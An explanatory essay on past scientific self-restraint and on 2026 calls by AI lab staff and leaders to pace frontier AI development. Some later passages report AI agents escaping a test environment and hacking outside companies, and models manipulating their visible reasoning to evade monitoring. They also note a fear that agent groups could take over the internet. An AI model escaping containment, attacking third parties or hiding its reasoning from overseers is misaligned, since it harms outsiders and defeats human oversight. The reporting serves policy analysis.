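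Money does not fully explain why staff signed. Some signers held visas tied to OpenAI, and AIPressRoom records that Boris Power, the head of applied research, wrote that he would lose his by resigning but considered this a detail. Staff may also have sincerely believed that Altman's dismissal would wreck a company they cared about. Loyalty and self-interest were both reasons to sign, so it is hard to separate them.

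The board's problem would have been just as serious if 97 percent of the staff had threatened to quit over safety, because a company can't function without its people. The revolt shows that staff have this power, but not that they would use it against their own financial interest. A safety walkout would probably attract far fewer people and face investors who wanted it to fail. The statement lab employees signed in July 2026 drew a much smaller share of staff than the 2023 letter, even though signing it didn't require them to threaten anything. Better precedents for a safety walkout are campaigns that offered staff no financial gain, such as the one that led Google to give up Project Maven, a military contract, in 2018.

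### Should worried researchers stay?

A worried researcher might leave her lab to avoid contributing to something dangerous. The usual argument for staying is that her departure would hardly slow the lab, while her replacement might care less about safety. In the toy model, one departure from a lab of 1,000 equally productive researchers reduces output by about 0.05 percent, or not at all if the lab finds an equally good replacement. If she stays, she might notice a danger that outsiders can't see, or persuade her manager to delay a release. Liguori left DeepMind herself, but she told Steinhorn that AI regulation can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else.

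Resignations can also weaken the position of the researchers who remain. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers would join a walkout if at least 30 people took part. If 20 of the 40 resign over safety and the lab replaces them with people who aren't worried, the 20 still willing are too few for a walkout. The field may have lost its best chance of stopping the other 80 researchers' work, in exchange for depriving the lab of 20 people's work for a few months. To restore the original 40, each person who resigns would have to win over one of the people still there.

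Researchers can influence a company by resigning publicly. Liguori had supported the DeepMind union, which lost a member when she resigned. But employees who remained thought the bad publicity might have made managers more cautious about fighting the union, and her campaign led the company to reconsider its lifelong ban on disparagement. A quiet resignation would probably have done neither. The case for leaving therefore depends largely on whether researchers are able and willing to explain why they left. Hinton also left Google so that he could speak freely.

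A serious weakness of the argument for staying is that it includes no condition for leaving. A researcher can always say that her replacement would be worse and that her influence will matter more next year. She is also likely to find this convincing because it lets her keep her salary and shares. Bengio's account of how he once dismissed doubts about his own work suggests that even eminent scientists can reason this way without noticing. The claim about replacements is also doubtful. If frontier researchers are scarce enough to have leverage, a lab can't easily replace them, so someone who stays for her influence shouldn't also assume that she is easy to replace.

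Critics can add that employing worried staff makes a lab look responsible, which could reassure customers and help it recruit other people who care about safety. A safety researcher's influence may outweigh the help she gives the company's image if she can delay a release, but probably doesn't if managers regularly ignore her warnings.

A researcher can test the argument for staying by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as a release that went ahead after a failed safety test, and telling a colleague she trusts. She could also sign a conditional pledge and stay for now. But if she waits to use her influence, the company may no longer need her by the time she tries. If AI can fully substitute for people, a walkout by half the staff would reduce output by 13 percent when AI does half the research labour, but by 5 percent when AI does 80 percent of it.

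## When have scientists restrained their own field before, and what made it work?

Biologists, physicists and AI researchers have all tried to hold back work that alarmed them. In one case a whole field stopped certain experiments for months, but in another no leading lab did what tens of thousands of people had signed an appeal for. The number of signers had little to do with the difference in results.

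### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. An article on the Nobel Prize website traces the first worries to a molecule that contained the whole genome of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist whose laboratory made the molecule, planned to put it into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he put off the experiment after colleagues objected.

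In April 1974 Berg met a small group of leading biologists at MIT, and that July they published an open letter in *Science*. They asked scientists to postpone the most dangerous experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or inserting DNA from tumour viruses, until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, they also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to draft guidelines.

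Many scientists protested the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and describes it as "universally observed". A secret experiment might have escaped notice, so it is safer to say that no breach came to light. Still, academics had little reason to cheat, because the reward for a new experiment was a published paper, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

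The moratorium also required only a limited sacrifice. It lasted about seven months and stopped everyone's riskiest experiments at once, while the rest of the field kept working. The scientists who asked for it were among those best placed to do the forbidden experiments, so they were giving up something themselves. Grace notes in a case study that the technology was only a few years old and progressing quickly, so rapid progress alone doesn't make a pause impossible.

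In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar and agreed to let most of the research resume. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and, in some cases, weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which left a mostly technical question that biologists could settle in a few days. Peer pressure had enforced the moratorium. The NIH replaced it with guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw grants from scientists who broke them.

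The NIH had no such power over companies. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one experiment by John Morrow, who had helped move frog genes into bacteria, both increased scientists' fears and encouraged entrepreneurs. Genentech, founded in 1976, followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, but they hardly restricted its work. In the race to make human insulin, its scientists and their partners built the gene chemically, and the guidelines were much less strict about synthetic genes. Rivals at Harvard who worked with natural human DNA had to take their experiment to a military laboratory in Britain. Genentech and its partners won in 1978, and the NIH soon began relaxing its rules because the feared accidents had not happened.

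The Asilomar moratorium was over before anybody had a product to sell, and the guidelines loosened as the industry grew. Asilomar is good evidence that academics can pause their research for some months, but it doesn't show whether companies would give up a valuable product for years.

### The physicists who refused "Star Wars" money

Ten years later, American physicists tried to withhold their work from their government. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a programme to build defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. In spring 1985 its managers began recruiting university scientists and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded by pledging to refuse SDI money. In one version of the pledge, reproduced by the American Physical Society, signers promised "neither to solicit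 nor accept SDI funds".

The Cornell organisers argued that the programme depended on individual scientists at every level of research, as Physics Today reported when they began collecting signatures. They also wanted to deny the programme their universities' prestige, which they thought it needed to win over Congress.

By October 1985 people on more than 40 campuses were circulating the pledge, and at 12 of them most of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson (1985). After a year it had 6,500 signers, 3,700 of them faculty and the rest graduate students. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that, by the organisers' count, 57 percent of faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed. More than 500 British scientists made a similar promise, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects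 SDI*.

A telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society found nearly two opponents of SDI for every supporter, according to Physics Today (1986). The poll is evidence of opposition independent of the petition, which can exaggerate how widely people agree. A new group of scientists in favour of the programme claimed that thousands agreed with them, but Physics Today counted around 90 signers, about half of them physicists.

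Most physicists opposed SDI, could see that their colleagues did too, and in many departments had publicly promised to act. The programme went ahead anyway because it could find other people to do the work. Much of it went to weapons laboratories and defence contractors, whose staff were unlikely to sign such a pledge. Even at Cornell, the engineer J.R. Shealy used SDI money for research on growing semiconductor crystals. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that Shealy saw SDI as a way to pay for that research rather than as a plan to shoot down missiles.

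Some Cornell activists originally wanted to ban SDI research from the campus. The university's vice-president for research told Physics Today he believed they dropped the idea because it would create an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. Without a ban, each scientist was free to decide, and only colleagues' disapproval could enforce the pledge.

The 57 percent is a good measure of opinion but a poor measure of how much labour the pledge withheld, because many signers gave up nothing by signing. A physicist who studied galaxies probably had no use for missile-defence money, but her signature counted as much as that of a laser specialist who could have run a laboratory on it.

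The pledge may have worked better as persuasion. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, though budget deficits and worries about arms control could explain much of that. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* counted nearly 7,000 signers at more than 110 departments. But the programme continued until 1993, when the Clinton administration replaced it with more modest missile defences.

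### The call not to create mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life almost always uses only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) explains why the idea frightens biologists. Immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium, antibiotics might not work on it, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it. If it escaped, it could infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

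In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned that nobody should create mirror organisms without "compelling evidence for reassurance". The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. More importantly, it included former front-runners in the effort to build mirror life, some of whom had received a multimillion-dollar American grant for it in 2019. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create it but had changed their minds. As in 1974, people who could have done the work were refraining from it and asking others to refrain too. Their example also inspired the conditional pledge proposed for frontier lab staff.

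Scientists appear to have heeded the call against creating mirror life so far. Some of those who made the call wrote for Think Global Health that they knew of nobody whose long-term goal was to create it. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. But the World Health Organization says in a question-and-answer document (WHO, 2026) that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. Both accounts could be true if people are building mirror parts for other purposes.

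Ireland reports that several American funders have confirmed they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life. This gives the call some force beyond peer pressure. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But by February 2026 no major scientific body had put one in place, and Britain's national research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

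Scientists currently give up little by accepting this restraint. Most experts think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, and no company sells anything that depends on it. Researchers can still make mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. The United Nations University considers the risk from mirror molecules low and the risk from mirror cells that can reproduce extraordinarily high.

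Drawing a line between work on mirror drugs and work on mirror cells is harder. A mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery that makes a cell's proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland that he would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell. Others fear that broad restrictions would stifle useful research, and *Mirror Life* (2025) points to a debate in *Nature* about where the red lines should be.

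Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, doubts that the danger is so great. He told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage", and he was unconvinced by such an early alarm. But an early alarm has one practical advantage, since few people have built careers or companies on the forbidden work.

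That advantage may not last. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reported. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, one of the scientists who issued the warning, can imagine a drug company someday promising to build mirror life safely and keep it contained. That company would be in much the same position as Genentech, with a far more dangerous product.

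Enforcement would also require a way to catch violators. Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, but finding a laboratory that is trying to build it is a separate problem. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) see voluntary promises by scientists and funders as a step towards government action, and the scientists in Think Global Health agree that self-restraint "is not enough".

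### The boycott of KAIST

AI researchers had their own quick success in 2018. In February, KAIST, one of South Korea's top universities, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Korean media reported that the centre would work on unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. On 4 April more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, announced that they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" (Fortune, 2018). They wanted KAIST's president to promise that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

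According to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*, the signers would have refused to visit KAIST, host its staff or cooperate with its research programmes. They had already asked for the promise and not received it. Conn's (2018) *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* records that the university responded within hours of the boycott becoming public, and that the researchers ended it on 9 April. The South China Morning Post's *Boycott ends after South Korean university pledges to not build ‘killer robots’* gives the final number of signers as 56.

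It is less clear that the boycott changed any research. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, said the university had never intended to build such weapons, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. If that is true, there was no weapons work to stop, and even if it isn't, the signers won only a public promise and had no way to inspect the centre. Shin said the centre's work would include unmanned navigation, and software for that may also steer armed vehicles. The signers nevertheless accepted KAIST's guarantees, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*.

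The boycott's signers gave up almost nothing, since it lasted five days. KAIST had more to lose, because a university depends on contact with leading researchers abroad and can't replace them by offering somebody else more money.

### Google, from Project Maven to the Pentagon deal

Google's staff learned in March 2018 that their company was working on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones. Belfield records that 3,000 employees had signed an open letter against it by April, and The Next Web puts the eventual total at about 4,000. Several people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In October it also withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

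The staff had restrained Google, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Employees also had no control over Google's promise, which the company wrote, interpreted and, in February 2025, deleted. Two of them had seen this weakness in 2018, while fighting a censored search engine that Google was planning for China. Belfield quotes them warning colleagues that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

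In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Google says in the contract that its technology is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits, according to experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

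Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) described a staff letter against classified work. The letter had about 580 signatures when Google made the deal, roughly a seventh as many as in 2018. The total later reached about a thousand, but many staff didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, spent months trying to stop Google's Pentagon contract from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes having lunch with Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, seeking support from prominent AI scientists at a conference, and finally messaging the chief executive. He resigned in June. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October, had used sick leave and holiday to stop work for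 a time after Google announced the deal.

Other DeepMind staff looked for something more permanent than a petition. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they traced their anger to the promise deleted in 2025. In April 2026, 98 percent of British staff who voted chose to join two unions. Talks with the company then went badly. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British public body, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. It would have to respect the result of a ballot.

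### Did scarce talent and a shared culture explain the early successes?

In 2020, Belfield reviewed KAIST, Maven and similar campaigns and gave two main reasons for their success. AI researchers shared a strong culture, because they attended the same conferences and believed they were responsible for how people used their work. They also had bargaining power, because companies wanted to hire more of them than there were. Demis Hassabis, then the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that unhappy researchers should "vote with their feet", since they were in short supply.

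Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

Belfield also drew on research about when experts influence policy. Experts have the most influence when an issue is new and uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers, and when they are more united than their opponents. He expected AI researchers to keep their access but lose some influence as the issue became more political and people's positions hardened.

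Events since then fit his warnings better than his main explanation. Frontier researchers were still scarce in 2026, and DeepMind was paying large bonuses to keep some of them, yet Google signed the Pentagon deal. One reason may be that so many people were leaving for better-paid jobs at rival labs that a few resignations in protest made little difference. Access to senior leaders wasn't enough either, since Turner put the case directly to Google's chief scientist.

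The shared culture also proved easier to weaken than it had seemed. Belfield listed internal mailing lists and chat rooms among the tools that helped staff organise. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said the company afterwards closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists.

Belfield suggested treating staff, managers and the government as three parties who all had to agree before AI companies could start working widely with the military. In 2026 Google's managers and the Pentagon went ahead without the staff. Employees had blocked Maven only because managers chose to give way, and the union drive can be seen as an attempt to turn that informal influence into a right.

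Competition had changed as well. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others agreed to similar terms, so Google could say it was doing what everybody else did. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products. The contract Google could give up in 2018 was small next to its advertising income, but by 2026 Google had seen that refusing the government could lead to more than the loss of a contract.

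One of Belfield's conditions held up better. He expected companies that sell to the public to be more sensitive to protest, and OpenAI's Pentagon deal led to customer boycotts of ChatGPT as well as anger among its staff. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google's deal attracted less attention and Google conceded less, which suggests that staff win more concessions when customers are angry too.

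### GPT-2 and the six-month pause

The campaigns against military work were about how others would use AI. Two other attempts concerned the models themselves.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company held back the full version, fearing people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the whole model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI made and enforced this decision alone. It gave up little by waiting, because it wasn't selling GPT-2, though many researchers accused it of hype.

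No one else had agreed to wait, and in August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published a model the same size as GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's restraint therefore gave society perhaps six months to prepare. It also applied only to release, and OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times larger. The lasting effect is that labs now often test models for misuse and give a few outsiders access before releasing them widely.

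In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

No leading lab announced a pause, and no government ordered one. In May Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Musk was setting up a new AI company, xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, so the company may have done part of what the pause letter's signers wanted, for its own reasons. Instead of announcing a pause, the heads of the three leading labs signed the statement on extinction in May.

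The biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium in Berg's letter were postponing their own experiments, and they had already planned a conference to decide what came next. Few of the people who signed the pause letter could stop a training run at OpenAI or Google. The signers proposed that labs and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety rules, but no body existed to bring them together or decide when the rules were good enough.

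### What separates the cases

These seven cases are too poor a sample to estimate how often restraint succeeds. A biologist who quietly drops an alarming idea leaves no record, and a petition with twelve signatures rarely leaves much of one. Historians remember Asilomar partly because it worked, and people remember the pause letter partly because famous people signed it.

| Case | Who could do the forbidden thing | Money at stake | Was the forbidden act clear? | Could others detect a breach? | Funders and governments | Result |
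|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A few academic laboratories | Little at first | Yes | Yes, once published | Main funder in support | Held for seven months, then became rules |
| SDI pledge, 1985 | Thousands of scientists and many contractors | Large research budgets | Yes | Mostly | Government opposed | Programme continued |
| KAIST, 2018 | One university centre | Little for the signers | Partly | Hardly | Not involved | University gave a promise |
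| Project Maven, 2018 | Google and its rivals | One contract, later many | Yes for Maven, less so for later work | Staff could, until the work became classified | Government opposed | Google's promise lasted until 2025 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Any group with modest funds | Little | Yes | Yes | Not involved | OpenAI waited nine months, others didn't |
| Pause letter, 2023 | A few large labs | A great deal | Partly | Hardly | No government acted | No leading lab joined |
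| Mirror life, since 2024 | Very few laboratories so far | Little so far | Yes for the final step | Hardly | Several funders in support | Holding in 2026 |

The table's seven cases are too few to show which feature caused success, since five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways. But one failed case that had a feature is enough to show that the feature doesn't guarantee success. The SDI pledge had a clear rule and wide support but didn't stop the programme. Only OpenAI had to agree to hold back GPT-2, but that didn't help much because two students could copy it. The number of people who could break a restriction seems to matter more than the number who have to agree to it.

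Financial incentives fit the results best. Where restraint lasted, the people involved had little income to lose, and Google dropped its promise as military contracts became normal for its rivals. Outside backing also seems to help restraint last. The NIH could enforce rules on academics long after the excitement of Asilomar had faded, whereas the physicists and Google's staff opposed the government that wanted to pay for the work.

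Frontier AI shares some of the features that helped earlier restraint succeed. Only a few labs can train the most capable models, though others follow within months. Inspectors could detect a large training run more easily than research on better algorithms. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have exposed the breach by publishing the work, but AI labs can keep their discoveries private. Some proposals define the forbidden act more clearly than others. "Stop advancing AI capabilities" could cover almost anything a lab does, while a limit on the computing power used in one training run is fairly precise.

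Frontier AI's funding is unlike that in any of the cases where restraint lasted. The labs' main funders are investors who expect growth, so they are unlikely to enforce restraint as the NIH did. A government could, but in the best-known case of a lab refusing the American government's terms, the government punished the lab.

Researchers could improve their chances by restricting a narrow practice that no lab yet depends on for income. For example, they might agree never to let an AI system train its successor without a person reviewing the changes. They would have to agree early, as biologists did when they adopted their moratorium two years before Genentech was founded. An AI lab that was already saving months by skipping human review would give up much more by making the same promise.

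## What happened when AI company staff asked for a slower pace in 2026?

In June 2026, when its AI was already writing most of the company's code, Anthropic called for a way to pause advanced AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, head of its research institute, wrote that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reported. They wanted each lab to be able to check that its rivals had stopped, so that nobody could use a slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". They expected that without such checks, the least cautious developers would catch up. Anthropic promised to study how a pause could work but did not promise to pause.

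OpenAI had taken a different position a day earlier. It wanted democratic governments to set the rules and objected to leaving the pace of AI to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". The two positions are compatible, since labs could build ways to check one another and governments could decide when to use them. But neither company offered to slow down first, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

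In February, Anthropic had also rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company can withdraw a promise it made alone, so anyone who wanted a dependable slowdown had reason to look for something that would bind every lab.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

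In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked outside companies. Days later, on 28 July, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. Their one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that the world might need more time and had no way to get it.

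The signers wanted a pause to be possible later, with a third party to support it. They did not ask any lab to slow down, and they proposed no speed limit or date. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

People with different views on slowing or stopping AI development signed this modest request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signer opposed stopping. Dean Ball had criticised the 2025 statement on superintelligence for not explaining how a moratorium would work. He had since joined OpenAI, and he signed because he thought having no plan for slowing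 down would be negligent, though he didn't know whether anyone would need one. John Schulman wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

A copy of the list from launch day has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. The statement therefore had support from company leaders, unlike the letters in which Google's staff opposed their own managers.

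Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some of them worked at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed under his own name. They may have worried about future employers or online abuse rather than their managers, but people who won't publicly sign a request their boss supports seem unlikely to join a public walkout against their boss's wishes.

### How many of the staff signed?

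The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces signing rates that Andrew Trask calculated on the evening of the launch:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees according to LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The employee numbers are the weak part of this calculation. LinkedIn counts omit staff without profiles and include former staff who haven't updated theirs. The Google row also appears to divide signatures from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone, since one signer was a security officer at Google Cloud. The true share of DeepMind's staff who signed was therefore probably lower.

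The totals also include recruiters, salespeople and other staff, so they don't give the share of researchers who signed. If researchers and engineers made up 40 percent of Anthropic's staff and 80 percent of its signatures, about 20 percent of them would have signed, twice the published figure. Mowshowitz observes that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people signed. The number of signatures kept growing and passed 1,200 the next day.

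Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's. They may have been more worried, or they may have found signing easier because their chief executive had signed. Meta's staff had no such encouragement. On the day of the launch, their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A signature from Meta is therefore better evidence of independent concern than one from Anthropic, though far fewer Meta staff signed. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. Its absence matters because the least worried company can keep the others racing.

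### Too much, too little, or insincere?

Critics attacked the statement on several grounds. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signers had partly anticipated this objection by asking for an international effort, but they couldn't promise that China would join.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the signers of bad faith: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to Amodei but not to a research engineer, who can stop only her own work. The leaders cited competitive pressure, as the signers had in the statement. That is a good explanation for why a lab wouldn't stop for a year, but a less convincing reason not to delay one model by a few weeks, as Anthropic later did.

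Others suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep out smaller rivals. The Next Web describes this as an accusation rather than a proven motive. A limit on frontier training would mainly restrict the companies already at the frontier, but expensive inspections could favor companies that can afford them. Nobody had designed the tools yet, so critics couldn't know which kind of rule would result.

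Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the text was too weak. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" and praised the signers for admitting that progress might outrun control and that society might need to buy time. But he objected to the opening about a "dramatically better future". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if they opened their warning by praising the commute. He also thought a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches when a signer might mean the end of humanity.

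Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was soft but thought Soares was too harsh. He thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because a blunter text would have lost signers. That is probably true, but the ambiguity also limited what signers could learn about one another. An employee who read the list knew that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors wanted the means to slow down, but not how many of them feared extinction, or how many would accept a slowdown if she proposed one the following week.

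### The warnings of early September

In July, the labs' staff asked government for help in building ways to slow AI development. On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to act without waiting for governments. In Bores, Gounardes and colleagues' (2026) *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, they asked every frontier lab to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The labs would negotiate it together, and outsiders could verify that they complied. The legislators still wanted laws, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

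OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that week. On 6 September, three days after the legislators' statement, Pachocki published his warning about scaling at full speed. He wanted to turn the labs' own safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He expected the current path to greatly accelerate deep-learning research, but wrote that this was not necessarily the right thing for researchers to do collectively.

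Pachocki was concerned because OpenAI relies heavily on reading what its reasoning models write before they answer to catch bad behaviour, and this was becoming less reliable. The company's tests indicated that this was partly because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they could do more without writing anything down. If researchers lose their main way of checking a model, delaying its release may not make it safer unless they also find a new way to check it.

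On the day of Pachocki's post, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Alex Bores, one of the five legislators, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

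Jacob Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. Unlike signing, resigning had an obvious financial cost, because he had worked there for four months and his shares would have started to vest after six. Axios contrasted him with other researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised both companies: "Neither company is acting responsibly."

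Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected the race to make companies cut corners. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people justify pressing on. Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed him, thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Sofia Liguori, who left DeepMind in October over its military work, had also signed the July statement.

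The staff had asked the US administration for help, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on the day Coxon resigned. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Sam Altman was more receptive. At a staff meeting that week, he discussed a voluntary safety pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Siddiqui links the change of tone to resignations, researchers' viral warnings and disclosures about rogue agents. But OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

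### Amodei's plan

On 12 September the head of Anthropic went further than the staff had in July, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the July incident, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could do enormous damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet.

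His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so they can check its training methods and whether it keeps its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can find a way to verify it.

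Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm they had done so.

Amodei also explained that he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of research on real examples could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable account of what a pause is for, but it does little to reassure people who wanted the rules for a pause to be ready before the labs needed them.

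Other company leaders quickly supported the essay. Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, reported their support the day the essay came out, and Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described it two days later as gaining traction. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. A Google signer of the July statement had already named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the leaders who supported having the ability to slow down.

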